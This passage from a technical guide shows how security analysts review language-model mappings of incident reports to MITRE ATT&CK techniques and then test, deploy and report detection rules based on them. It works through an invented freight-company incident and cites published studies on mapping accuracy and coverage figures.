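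These checks test only the mappings the model proposed. To find omissions, the reviewer has to put the list aside, read the whole report and mark every behaviour that has no mapping yet.

### CISA's guidance

A reviewer checking a model's list starts with an identifier and looks for a matching behaviour in the report. CISA's mapping guide has analysts start with the behaviour. They find it in the report, research it, work out which tactic it served, and only then look for a technique and sub-technique. Starting with the identifier is quicker, but the reviewer should switch to CISA's order to find behaviours the model missed, since these have no identifier to start from.

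The guide warns of three common mistakes, and models make all of them. *Leaping to conclusions* means settling on a technique before there is enough evidence. Researchers found an example when they ran an existing extraction system on a published njRAT report. The report stated that the malicious file's delivery method was unknown, but the system listed T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment, based only on the fact that the file had reached its victims.

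*Missed opportunities* are techniques that an analyst overlooks because the report only implies them or describes them unclearly. The same njRAT report described a backdoor that communicated with an outside domain on port 1177. A model given a simple prompt missed T1571 (Non-Standard Port). To find it, a reader has to connect the port number to the sentence's description of how the attacker controlled the machine.

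*Miscategorisation* is choosing the wrong technique after misreading or misunderstanding the entries. The main remedy is to reread the descriptions. CISA's Decider tool, which Limmer introduced in *Helping Cyber Defenders “Decide” to Use MITRE ATT&CK*, can also help. It asks a series of questions about the attacker's activity and leads the user to a tactic, technique or sub-technique. Decider dates from 2023, so a team should check which ATT&CK release its copy contains.

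CISA also tells analysts not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless the source states it explicitly or there is no other technical explanation for the behaviour. This is compatible with its warning about missed opportunities, which calls for considering what a report implies, if analysts treat an implication as a reason to look for more evidence. A reviewer who finds a hint in the text can go back to the logs, but should add the technique only if the logs confirm it or no other explanation remains.

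Finally, CISA recommends peer review, in which a second analyst reads the report with the proposed techniques marked on it. This can bring out techniques that the first analyst missed, expose individual biases and make a team's mappings more consistent. MITRE's own ATT&CK team reviews new mapping content at least twice before release. (How many errors a second reader catches in practice is a separate question.)

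### The freight company's six mappings

The freight company's incident took place on one Windows computer, so the software checks the model's six identifiers against the Enterprise section of version 20.1. T1070.099 fails because T1070 has no such sub-technique. The other five pass. MITRE revoked and deprecated no Enterprise techniques in version 20, so identifiers that were valid in 19.2 still are. A second analyst then reads the report and reaches these verdicts:

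| Identifier | Evidence in the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| T1059.001, PowerShell | Sentence 1: the intruder ran a PowerShell script | Accept |
| T1053.005, Scheduled Task | Sentence 2: the script created an hourly task | Accept |
| T1071.001, Web Protocols | Sentence 4: traffic on port 443 | Hold until someone checks the network logs |
| T1485, Data Destruction | Sentence 5: the intruder deleted its own files | Replace with T1070.004, File Deletion |
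| T1003.001, LSASS Memory | None | Reject |
| T1070.099 | No such entry | Reject |
| T1036, Masquerading (missing from the model's list) | Sentence 3: a false svchost.exe | Add |

The PowerShell and scheduled-task mappings need little discussion because the report explicitly describes both behaviours. The model's output didn't include a tactic for the scheduled task, but Persistence is a reasonable choice because an hourly task keeps the program running after an interruption.

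T1071.001 is harder to check. MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol* describes the technique as sending commands to a compromised machine, and often receiving the results, inside web traffic. Sentence 4 gives only a port number. Any program can use port 443, and some send other kinds of traffic through it because firewalls usually leave it open. The sentence also doesn't show whether the traffic carried commands. Mapping to the parent technique instead wouldn't help, since the reviewer would still need to know which protocol the program used.

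The mapping may well be true, so the analyst holds it and asks for more evidence. MITRE's *Detection of Web Protocol-Based C2 Over HTTP, HTTPS, or WebSockets* (2025) lists places to look, including network logs of web requests and encrypted sessions, and the Sysmon events that record which process opened a connection or looked up a domain name. If those logs show the fake svchost.exe making regular web requests to the outside address, the analyst can accept T1071.001 and quote the log entries. If they show some other protocol, the analyst removes the mapping.

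T1485 (Data Destruction) is the wrong category. It covers attackers who destroy data so that the victim can't use it, as in sabotage. This intruder deleted a script and two temporary files it had brought or written, which closely fits MITRE's description of File Deletion (T1070.004). The model labelled the invented T1070.099 "artefact clean-up", so that mapping probably came from the same sentence. A single mapping to T1070.004 therefore replaces both.

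Nothing in the report supports T1003.001. The analyst could reasonably worry that the intruder stole passwords anyway, since many do, and could search the computer's logs for access to lsass.exe. That search would be a new investigation, and the technique stays off the list until the analyst finds evidence of it.

The model missed the masquerading in sentence 3. The real svchost.exe runs from a Windows system folder, but the intruder's scheduled task started a program of the same name from C:\Users\Public. Someone might object that adding T1036 is an inference of the kind CISA forbids, since the report doesn't use the word "disguise", but it is hard to think of another explanation. The evidence is specific enough for T1036.005, the sub-technique for copying a legitimate name or location, and the analyst should record the mapping at that level.

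The analyst's final list contains four confirmed techniques, two of which were among the model's six. The model's precision is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and its recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.50, for an F1 of 0.40. If the logs later confirm the web traffic, precision rises to 3 ÷ 6, or 0.50, and recall to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, for an F1 of 0.55.

### What to write down

The verdicts need a written record, because the next people to use the mappings won't have read the report. For the mapping that the analyst replaced, the record could look like this:

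| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The report shows T1485, Data Destruction (proposed by the model) |
| Quoted evidence | Sentence 5: "the intruder deleted the script and two temporary files it had written" |
| Observed or capability | Observed |
| Release | Enterprise, version 20.1 |
| Verdict | Replace with T1070.004, File Deletion |
| Reason | The intruder removed its own files. The report mentions no loss of company data. |
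| Reviewer | Second analyst (by name) |
| Date | 24 November 2026 |

The quotation should be exact, so that anyone can search for it, and long enough to show who did what, because "deleted" on its own would fit both techniques. For a log event, the record must include the time, machine and event code.

The release matters even when the identifier stays the same, because the description can change. MITRE last changed the entry for File Deletion on 11 September 2026, so a reviewer who read an earlier description may have compared the evidence with different wording. If the reviewer records the release, a later reader can look up the text the reviewer used.

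The reason field takes the most effort, and people will be tempted to leave it blank or write "matches description". One sentence is usually enough if it names the deciding fact. For T1071.001, the entry could be "port number only; protocol and purpose unknown", so the next analyst also knows what to look for.

The reviewer should record rejected mappings too. If the SOC gives the same report to a model again next month, the model may suggest T1003.001 again, and without a record somebody will have to repeat the search. Techniques that the reviewer adds, such as T1036.005, also need a record because nobody has checked them yet. A colleague should check them against the evidence, just as the reviewer checked the model's mappings.

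Software can fill in the claim, release, reviewer and date, and copy in the passage the model cited. The analyst still has to judge the passage, mark whether it describes observed behavior or a capability, and write the verdict and the reason.

### Methods that tie the model to evidence

Some newer mapping methods produce much of this record themselves. She and colleagues designed MEVINCE to address a model's tendency to treat ATT&CK's descriptions as evidence. They had tested this on the njRAT report, which covers 21 techniques and sub-techniques. With a simple prompt, a model found five of them and added three wrong ones. When a search tool also supplied relevant ATT&CK descriptions, the model found only three and added 12 wrong ones. The descriptions gave it more techniques to suggest but no more facts about the attack.

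MEVINCE separates the facts from the suggestions in five steps:

1. A language model breaks the report into short statements. For each, it keeps the source passage, records who did what to what, how and why, and assigns one of the six kinds, such as observed or capability.
2. An ordinary program translates the statements into a fixed vocabulary of 450 labels for actions, objects, goals and mechanisms. It groups related statements, for example a registry key and the program that the key starts.
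3. The program compares these labels with profiles of the ATT&CK techniques in the same vocabulary. It draws up a shortlist, which includes techniques that people or models easily confuse with the likely ones.
4. The language model accepts, rejects or abstains on the main candidates. It must cite statements from the report and note any missing proof.
5. The program checks the citations and the requirements for each technique. An acceptance without a valid citation becomes an abstention, and background, advice or speculation alone is never enough.

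The freight company's analyst abstained on T1071.001. The candidate remains available for review with a note of what is missing, and nobody presents it as something that happened.

She and her colleagues tested the method on 55 malware reports and compared it with other ways of using the same model, GPT-4o. They counted a mapping as correct only if it named the exact technique or sub-technique, and they averaged the scores over the reports.

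| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Prompt with retrieved ATT&CK descriptions | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| MEVINCE | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MEVINCE had twice the precision of the prompt with retrieved descriptions, but lower recall. Still, on average more than 60% of the mappings it accepted for a report were absent from the reference labels. Some of those may be correct, because the labels came from MITRE's records of which techniques a report supports, and MITRE doesn't record every behaviour in a report. These 55 reports were also used while designing the method, so results on new reports could be worse.

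The final check contributed less than its place in the design suggests. It removed 25 wrong mappings and three right ones, about one for every two reports. One of the wrong mappings involved the Medusa ransomware. The model had accepted T1048, Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, because of a statement that the attackers stole data before encrypting it. The statement didn't mention a protocol, so the mapping had the same weakness as the one in the freight company's port number example. The program rejected it because the technique had scored poorly in the search and matched none of the profile's labels, so a better-ranked technique with an equally weak citation might have survived.

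An audit of the citations supports the same conclusion. After the final check, 438 mappings remained, and each cited at least one statement that the researchers could trace to the report. None had a note of missing evidence serious enough to block it. The audit established that the cited passages exist, but She and colleagues did not ask experts whether each passage was sufficient evidence for its technique. They still call for human review before anyone relies on the results for something important.

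The main benefit for the reviewer is probably the time saved in finding evidence, although She and colleagues haven't measured it. Each mapping comes with its quotation, the kind of statement it is and any gaps in the proof, so the reviewer can immediately compare the evidence with the technique's description. An analyst can also reject the mapping but keep the observation, as with the files the freight company's intruder deleted.

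The method helps least with omissions. Its full shortlists averaged about 110 techniques per report but contained only 65% of the labelled ones. The model can propose a technique from outside the shortlist only if that technique has a profile. The 651 profiles come from version 19.2, and version 20 has 706 identifiers, so at least 55 current entries can reach the list only if a reviewer adds them.

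## Review before a mapping shapes a detection rule

The freight company's second analyst rejected T1003.001 because nothing in the incident report supports it. If nobody had checked and the SOC had passed the model's six identifiers straight to its detection engineers, the mistake would have continued to affect detection after the report was finished, because a detection rule keeps running until somebody removes it.

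### What a wrong mapping does to detection

A wrong mapping can prompt a rule for behaviour that did not occur. If the mapping lists T1003.001, an engineer writes a query for programs that open lsass.exe. The query may work as intended, but antivirus software also opens lsass.exe, so junior analysts get more alerts to sort. An analyst who knows that the rule came from the finance incident may take each alert as a sign that the same intruder is back, and the tier 3 threat hunters may spend days looking for stolen passwords. Meanwhile, nobody has written the rule needed after this incident, which would detect a fake svchost.exe.

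A wrong mapping can also mislabel a rule that works. Suppose the company already has a query that catches the deletion of scripts from temporary folders, and the engineer gives it the model's tag, T1485 (Data Destruction). The rule still raises the same alerts, but an analyst who opens one now sees "Data Destruction" and may start checking backups instead of investigating what the intruder wanted to hide. A hunter who searches old alerts for the correct tag, T1070.004 (File Deletion), won't find this one.

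The same tag also marks a gap as filled. If a saboteur wipes the company's file servers, a query for scripts in temporary folders may miss it. Nobody has written a rule for mass destruction because the rule list and the coverage map already have an entry under T1485. This error is the hardest to notice because it produces no alerts to triage, and hunters who concentrate on techniques without a rule will skip T1485.

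### Models that label existing rules

Many SOCs have a backlog of rules with missing or doubtful tags, and a model can propose the tags. Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, built a system for this that works in six steps:

1. A language model extracts the concrete details from a rule, such as process names, file names and registry keys.
2. A search agent looks them up on the web. For example, it finds that soaphound.exe is a tool for listing the contents of Active Directory.
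3. The model rewrites the rule as a plain description, using what the search found.
4. A second agent works out which kind of log data the rule reads, in ATT&CK's own terms.
5. Another agent proposes a list of techniques that might fit.
6. The model compares each technique's official description with the rule, gives its reasons and a confidence score, and drops anything below 0.8.

The test used 360 of Splunk's public rules, with Splunk's own tags as the correct answers. With GPT-4-Turbo, the system had an average recall of 0.75 and an average precision of 0.52, so nearly half of the tags it proposed for a typical rule were not among Splunk's. A single prompt to the same model scored 0.46 for recall and 0.31 for precision. Small models that a SOC could run on its own hardware did badly, with the best reaching 0.34 and 0.28.

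Most of the improvement came from the web search. Recall was 0.46 when the later steps received the raw rule, 0.54 when they received a plain description, and 0.75 when the description included the search results. The last score is a little hard to trust because a live search could in principle lead to Splunk's own page for the rule, which includes its tags. The researchers chose rules created or modified after the models' training data ended, but that precaution doesn't cover a live search.

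Some of the "wrong" tags were also defensible. One rule alerts when a user has been locked out of an account more than five times. Splunk tags it T1078, Valid Accounts, but Wudali and colleagues point out that T1110, Brute Force, also fits. Another rule looks for a particular registry path and the word "FORMS". It concerns a flaw in Outlook, but even a human reviewer couldn't work that out from the query. The engineer who writes a rule should therefore state its purpose in the description.

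Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) tried the same task on 973 rules for Snort, a program that inspects network traffic, in *Labeling NIDS Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini explained their labels, but conventional trained classifiers were more accurate. In the RAM experiment, the full system outperformed the classifiers. The web search may explain the difference, but the rules also differed, and network traffic shows little of what happened inside a computer. Both experiments used models from 2024, so the results are early. For now, they support having a model suggest tags and a person decide on each one.

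### Models that write the rule

*IntelEX* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that goes further and writes the rule itself "without human intervention". The system first extracts techniques from a threat report, and a separate model then checks whether each one is really there. On 16 reports with 171 labelled techniques, the system had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.77, so nearly one in five of the techniques it passed on was wrong.

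GPT-4o-mini then writes Sigma rules from the report and the list of techniques. An ordinary program converts each rule into a Splunk query and tries to run it. If Splunk returns an error, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to 30 times, after which the system discards the rule. Finally, GPT-4o acts as judge and rejects rules that are irrelevant to the report or too general. It rejected one rule that was supposed to catch process injection, in which malware hides inside another program. The rule matched only two file names, CalculatorApp.exe and hollow_process_name.exe. The first is the Windows calculator, and the second looks like a placeholder.

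The researchers simulated 61 small attacks on a Windows 10 machine, covering 13 tactics, and ran the rules over the 229,968 log entries that resulted. The headline F1, "up to 0.929", is the score for Persistence. Results for other tactics were very different:

| Tactic | Simulated attacks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Credential Access | 6 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
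| Defense Evasion | 10 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Exfiltration | 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Privilege Escalation | 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Three tactics reached 1.00, each with a single simulated attack. Across all 13, the simple average is 0.68, compared with 0.59 when the model wrote rules without the list of techniques. The list helped overall, though it made the Defense Evasion rules worse. The Credential Access attacks took passwords from password stores (T1555), so the table doesn't measure rules for lsass.exe.

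Xu and colleagues also put a decoy server on the internet for three months. They wrote 135 rules from the first month's attacks, and over the next two months these outperformed 366 public Sigma rules and 121 Splunk rules. The comparison is biased toward the new rules because they came from earlier attacks on the same server. A decoy has few legitimate users, so the trial is a weak test of how many false alarms the rules would cause at a working company.

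IntelEX creates a new difficulty for the reviewer because it uses the same list of techniques to write the query and to tag it. If the list wrongly includes credential dumping, the model can write a credential-dumping query and tag it correctly. The tag then matches the query, so the reviewer can find the error only by checking the source report. The paper's showcase example also contains a simpler error that a catalogue lookup would have caught. It pairs T1565 with the name "Impersonation", which was T1656 in ATT&CK at the time.

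The system generated an average of 18 rules from a report of about 400 words, in less than four minutes and for about four US cents. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per rule, reviewing those 18 rules takes six hours.

*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, AUTOSIGMA, which deliberately fills gaps in threat reports from outside databases because many reports are vague. If a report names a known group, AUTOSIGMA looks up the tools and techniques that ATT&CK lists for that group. It then splits the attack into steps and finds the most similar public Sigma rules to use as templates. One model writes a rule and a second criticises it, for up to five rounds.

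This is useful for a SOC that wants to prepare for everything a group is known to do, but risky for one that wants rules based only on a particular incident, since a technique the group used in the past can become a rule that appears to come from the report. The second model compares the rule with the enriched account of the attack, so the comparison gives no basis for rejecting a detail that the enrichment added. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues write that this judging step is "not designed to handle hallucinations", and they rely on other measures, such as less random output and specially trained models.

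One of their examples shows how easily a mapping can go beyond what its source supports. A sentence mentions that a group deployed Cobalt Strike, and the system infers T1071.001, Web Protocols. Cobalt Strike can use web traffic, but it can also use other channels, and the sentence doesn't mention a channel at all. The freight company's analyst held the same technique for the same reason.

### Rules that never fire

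A rule can be valid and still match nothing. For example, the Sysmon record of one process opening another stores the target's name in the TargetImage field. A model might instead write the equally plausible TargetProcessName. A Splunk search on a field that doesn't exist normally finds no events and gives no error, so a correction loop like IntelEX's would have nothing to send back to the model.

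Checks of a rule's structure also miss invented fields. To build training data from 3,635 public Sigma rules, *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) kept those that parsed and had a title, a log source, a detection section and a condition. This is a sensible way to clean a library, but a rule with an invented field can meet all of those criteria. The engineer therefore has to compare every field name with a real event from the SOC's own logs.

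The rule's format also limits what it can detect. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) explains that a Sigma rule examines one log record at a time and keeps no state between records. MITRE's detection strategy for T1003.001 looks for access to lsass.exe followed by a dump file, and a single Sigma rule can express only one of those two steps. *RulePilot* (2025) criticizes Sigma on similar grounds and generates rules in the SIEM's own query language, which supports more complex conditions.

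*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) shows that detection rules can look complete and still miss attacks. It describes a system that writes rules from templates, without a language model, after simulated attacks on web and AI applications. In the main calibration run, the system produced a rule for every attack that got through. Yet the first version of one rule set fired on none of 50 new attacks, because it relied on keywords that those attacks didn't use. After the developers added more flexible patterns, the rules fired on 30 or 31 of the 50 in tests on synthetic logs, but on only 15 in a real SIEM. A SOC should therefore test a rule in the SIEM where it will run, with examples that the rule's author hasn't seen.

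The broadest recent test of model-written rules is Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers carried out attacks on Linux machines, on Azure's container service and in the Azure cloud, and collected one to three days of logs that also contained normal activity. They gave an AI agent tasks such as "detect scheduled tasks created with this command". The agent could read threat reports, inspect the log tables and try out queries before submitting a Sigma rule and a working query.

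The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. The models averaged 0.585 on Linux, where many tasks involved a single step, but 0.282 in the cloud, where every task required the agent to connect events from several logs. Three of the five best models scored zero on at least one of their three runs. Newer models may well do better, but the tested agents could look at the log tables and correct their own queries, which a single prompt doesn't allow.

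The scoring also shows how little a good rule says about the mapping. The quality of the final rule counts for 65% of the score and correct ATT&CK techniques for only 7.5%, so an agent that got every technique wrong could still score 0.925. On the technique part, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.62. (The measure divides the techniques that the agent and the answer key have in common by all the techniques that either one lists.)

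### False indicators on blocklists

Models also extract *indicators*, traces such as file hashes, registry keys and network addresses. Many SOCs load these into blocklists, so an error can take effect without anyone writing a rule. Vasan and colleagues tested indicator extraction on the same 45 malware logs they used for technique mapping, in which two analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
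|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 1,107 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 1,109 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 1,011 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

All three models missed at least two thirds of the indicators. They picked values that looked malicious and overlooked ones that looked ordinary, such as a file that the malware had changed inside a normal software folder. The recall figures somewhat overstate the problem, because many of the labelled indicators were nearly identical paths produced by one behaviour. A simple rule that reported every file, key and address the malware had created or modified found all 1,472 indicators, along with 2,115 false positives.

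Precision matters more here because a false indicator does more harm than a missed one. When an indicator is missed, each recipient loses one chance to detect the malware, but another indicator may still catch it. A false indicator raises false alarms or blocks legitimate software in every organisation that uses the list. Even Opus 4.8 reported more than two wrong indicators per log on average. If 50 organisations automatically loaded the results from one log, they would have over 100 wrong entries between them and could not check any against the original evidence.

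The freight company could easily make this mistake. The hash of the intruder's fake svchost.exe is a good indicator because it identifies that particular file, but the filename is a poor one because every Windows computer runs a legitimate program called svchost.exe. Legitimate tools cause a similar problem, since a recipient's own administrators may use a tool that the intruder also used, such as Microsoft's ProcDump. Before the SOC shares an indicator, a reviewer should check whether the attacker brought it or used something that was already there.

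### From a reviewed mapping to a live rule

The checks need to happen in order, because each one assumes that the earlier ones succeeded.

1. **Start from a reviewed mapping.** The engineer receives the review record, with its quotation and verdict, and puts a link to it in the rule. A held mapping can justify a search of the logs, but not yet a permanent rule.
2. **Read the query against the evidence.** A reviewer goes through the conditions one by one and asks where each came from: the incident, the catalogue, or a template. Conditions from the catalogue are fine if the rule's description admits it. The reviewer also checks the field names.
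3. **Replay an attack.** The team performs the technique on a test machine, or replays saved logs of it, and confirms that the rule fires. At least one example should differ from those the author used.
4. **Run the rule on normal logs.** This gives a first estimate of the false alarms. A query that wrongly matches one event in a million sounds precise, but a SOC that collects 50 million events a day would get 50 false alerts daily.
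5. **Get a second reviewer in version control.** The team keeps its rules in a system that records every change and who approved it. The second reviewer sees the query, tag, test results and evidence together, and can refuse the change.
6. **Run a silent trial.** The rule runs on live data, but its matches go to a file that the engineers read and not to the alert queue.
7. **Deploy it, with an owner and a date for the next review.**

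The silent trial has to be long enough to show how often a rule raises false alarms. If false alarms occur at random and a trial produces none, the usual 95% upper limit on their rate is three divided by the length of the trial. A rule that raises none in 14 days could therefore still have a true rate of about 0.21 a day, or one or two a week. Many false alarms aren't random, and a two-week trial may miss those caused by a program that runs once a month.

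Engineers usually deal with false alarms by adding exclusions, which tell the rule to ignore a certain program or folder. Exclusions accumulate in rule libraries and tend to stay there, a pattern described in the full title of *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Each one gives attackers a place to hide, so exclusions need the same review as the original query.

SigmaHQ, which maintains the public Sigma library, has a similar process. Contributors propose rules on GitHub, automated checks test the format and run Windows rules over logs from clean machines, and maintainers read each rule before accepting it. A status such as "experimental", "test" or "stable" shows how far testing has gone. The maintainers can judge whether a query fits its tag, but they have never seen the freight company's incident report. Using a SigmaHQ rule therefore saves the SOC some work on the query, but the SOC still has to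 do all the work on the mapping.

If somebody later rejects the mapping, the SOC must find everything that depends on it. This is simple when each rule links to a review record, and close to impossible when the only link is an engineer's memory. Sigma gives every rule a permanent identifier, so the team can also trace copies under other names. Every dependent rule leaves service at first, and what happens next depends on what the mapping did:

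| Effect of the rejected mapping | What the SOC does |
|---|---|
| It prompted a new rule | Keep the rule out of service unless it passes review again for a different reason |
| It mislabelled a working rule | Correct the tag, restore the rule quickly, and relabel past alerts |
| It marked a gap as filled | List the technique as uncovered and decide whether to write a rule |

The team should also remove related blocklist entries, tell any organisation that received the mapping, and recheck investigations that relied on it. A working query shouldn't stay off for long because of a wrong tag, since the company loses the protection it provides while it is off.

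### The freight company's LSASS rule

Suppose the freight company skipped the first step because it wanted its rules tagged this week. An engineer, or a model, has turned T1003.001 into this Sigma rule:

```yaml
title: Program Reads LSASS Memory
status: experimental
description: Written after the finance workstation incident
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_access
detection:
  selection:
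    TargetImage|endswith: '\lsass.exe'
    GrantedAccess:
      - '0x1010'
      - '0x1FFFFF'
  condition: selection
tags:
  - attack.credential-access
  - attack.t1003.001
level: high
```

The log source corresponds to Sysmon event code 10. The two values under GrantedAccess are permissions that let one program read another's memory. The query matches the tag, and a reviewer who compares the rule with MITRE's description of T1003.001 will find nothing wrong.

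| Check | Result | What the SOC learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed mapping | The record says "Reject" | The incident gives no reason for this rule |
| Query read against the report | No sentence mentions lsass.exe or passwords | The description is false |
| Replayed attack | The rule fires when a tester dumps LSASS memory | The query can detect the technique |
| Normal logs | Antivirus software triggers the rule | It needs an exclusion |
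| Second reviewer | No quotation to approve | Someone skipped the first step |
| Silent trial | A few alerts from a monitoring tool | The likely workload for analysts |

Only the first two checks and the second reviewer's request for a quotation expose the mistake. The rule detects the replayed attack, and a hurried team could easily take that as confirmation of the mapping. But the replay proves only that the rule detects credential dumping by a tester, not that the intruder on the finance computer dumped credentials.

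The exclusion for antivirus software also needs care. The engineer should exclude the particular antivirus program, and preferably check its digital signature, rather than exclude every program in C:\Program Files. Reading LSASS memory takes administrator rights, and anyone with those rights can normally put a program in that folder.

The engineer can also use the query to search the finance computer's logs for password theft during the intrusion, which the analyst had left as a separate investigation. If the query finds nothing, the engineer must check whether Sysmon was recording event code 10 on that computer. Many configurations leave it off or record only part of it, and the query can't detect theft from events that weren't recorded.

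If the search finds no sign of credential dumping, the company may still want the rule, because many intruders read LSASS memory and the company may have no other way to detect it. The engineer can change the description to "general protection against credential dumping", remove the reference to the incident and resubmit the rule. The tag stays, because it correctly describes what the query detects.

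That rule now competes for the engineer's time with one that the incident does support, a query for any program called svchost.exe that starts outside the Windows system folders. This query would correspond to sentence 3 of the report and carry the tag T1036.005. If the finance computer was recording program starts during the intrusion, the query should fire on the incident's own logs.

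## Review before a mapping reaches executives and the board

At the end of the quarter, the freight company's board will receive the coverage map and a short paper on the finance incident. The directors decide how much to spend on security and where, but they don't read queries or Sysmon events. A mistake that reaches them can lead the company to spend money on a problem it may not have.

### How six identifiers become a priority

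In this example, nobody reviewed the model's list, and each person who handled it wrote an honest summary of the document in front of them. The example is invented, including the figures for the earlier quarter.

| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Five sentences on a script, a scheduled task, a fake system file, web traffic and deleted files | The raw logs |
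| Model's list | Six identifiers with short labels | The sentences |
| Monthly SOC summary | "Six techniques observed" | The identifiers, and the fact that a model proposed them |
| Quarterly trend | "Techniques per incident up from three to six" | Which incidents, and who counted |
| Board paper | "Intruders are after staff passwords. Credential theft is our first priority." | The count |

The mistake begins with the word "observed". The second analyst's list had four confirmed techniques and one on hold. Six is close enough to four or five that a director who asked whether the number was plausible would be reassured. The priority is much less accurate because it is based on the unsupported T1003.001. Whoever wrote the board paper probably chose that technique because stolen passwords sound worse than a scheduled task. Summary writers favour alarming items, so a dramatic fabrication is more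 likely to reach the board than a dull one.

Trends are also fragile because the method of counting can change between quarters. On the 45 malware logs that Vasan and colleagues used, GLM 5.2 proposed 260 techniques and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 388. A SOC that switched from GLM to Claude would report 49% more techniques from the same evidence.

CISA's mapping guide also warns about biases in threat reporting, which can distort a count even when every mapping in it is right:

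- Novelty bias: analysts write up new or unusual techniques and skip the routine ones.
- Visibility bias: a team reports what its own sensors can record.
- Producer bias: a few prolific publishers supply much of the material.
- Victim bias: some kinds of victim are more likely to report an attack, or to have others write about it.
- Availability bias: analysts pick the techniques that come to mind most easily.

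Visibility bias could easily distort the freight company's reports. If the company starts recording Sysmon event code 10 in January, it will see programs opening lsass.exe that it couldn't see in December. The next chart will show credential theft rising, although only the logging has changed.

Statements about what an attacker wanted are even less reliable. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels on different products' detection rules and found that products covering the same technique don't consistently cover the same threats. For example, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical queries for suspicious use of nslookup, a utility that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic tagged the activity as Command and Control and Splunk tagged it as Exfiltration. From the same log entries, a board could therefore be told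 that the intruder was controlling a computer or that the intruder was stealing data, depending on which product the company had bought.

Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as malware families and known vulnerabilities, that at least two of three commercial products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a single technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since two rules can catch different parts of the same attack. A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that the diversity might even be good. That seems right for analysts, who can open the rule, but the diversity doesn't help a director who sees only the label.

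### What a coverage percentage counts

A coverage percentage is usually the number of techniques with at least one tagged rule, divided by the number of techniques on the map. Suppose the freight company's rules had tags for 68 of the 227 Enterprise techniques before the incident, and T1003, T1070 and T1485 were not among them. The new rule for lsass.exe adds T1003. The query for deleted scripts, with the model's wrong tag, adds T1485 (Data Destruction). The total is now 70 of 227, or 31%.

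A reviewer then corrects the second tag to T1070.004, a sub-technique of T1070. The total is still 70 and the percentage still 31%, so a director who follows only the percentage will not see that the gap under T1485 has reopened.

Even a map with perfect tags needs careful reading. Virkud and colleagues collected the rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic in October 2022, when ATT&CK was at version 11 and had 191 Enterprise techniques. The products covered between 48% and 55% of them. When only rules with a high or critical risk score are counted, Splunk's coverage falls from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Roughly half the techniques each of those two products covered therefore depended on lower-scored rules, whose alerts a busy analyst would probably leave until last.

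Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. For 21 of the 53, the known detection methods work badly, often because they raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target infrastructure other than the computers these products watch, and eight happen on outside platforms. An attacker who studies a company's staff on social media, for example, leaves nothing in the company's logs. A cyber-risk assessment company told the researchers that some of its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure", but a board that sets a target of 90% would be asking its SOC for many noisy rules.

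Most newer coverage figures come from vendors with a commercial interest in them. CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules, found that its 2025 sample of company SIEMs covered an average of 21% of ATT&CK techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026) reports a trial in which a vendor's review found how one customer could increase its coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 techniques. Conifers, an AI security vendor, put average protection at 64%, according to Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026).

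| Who measured | Coverage | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Virkud and colleagues, commercial products | 48–55% | 191 techniques, for the rules each product ships |
| Virkud and colleagues, Sigma library | 79% | The same 191 techniques |
| CardinalOps (vendor) | 21% | ATT&CK techniques, for the rules in companies' own SIEMs |
| UltraViolet Cyber (vendor) | 27%, with a path to 61% | 222 techniques, one customer |
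| Conifers (vendor) | 64% | Only the techniques relevant to each organisation |

The percentages in these rows have different denominators, so they can't be ranked. Conifers leaves out techniques that don't apply to an organisation, which is sensible for setting priorities but means its figure can't be compared with the 21%. UltraViolet's 222 matches the number of Enterprise techniques in version 19. Version 20 has 227, so the customer's 136 techniques would come to 60% of that version, a drop of more than one point without any change to a rule.

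The UltraViolet announcement also cites "independent industry research" for an average coverage of 21%, the same figure CardinalOps published. If CardinalOps is the source, the announcement describes a vendor's figure as independent research, and a board paper that copied the announcement would repeat that description.

Vendors now produce scores specifically for executives and boards. Binary Defense advertises its coverage index as evidence for executive briefings and quarterly reports (Help Net Security, *Binary Defense expands NightBeacon with threat-aligned Detection Coverage Index*, 2026). The index weights techniques by the threats a customer faces, which is better than treating all of ATT&CK as equally important. But changing the weights can change the score, so a report that uses the score needs to include the weights.

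### Why a tagged rule is not proof of detection

In Vasan and colleagues' test, the public Sigma library's tags covered 61 of the 62 labelled techniques (98%), but its rules recovered only 37 of the 254 technique labels (15%).

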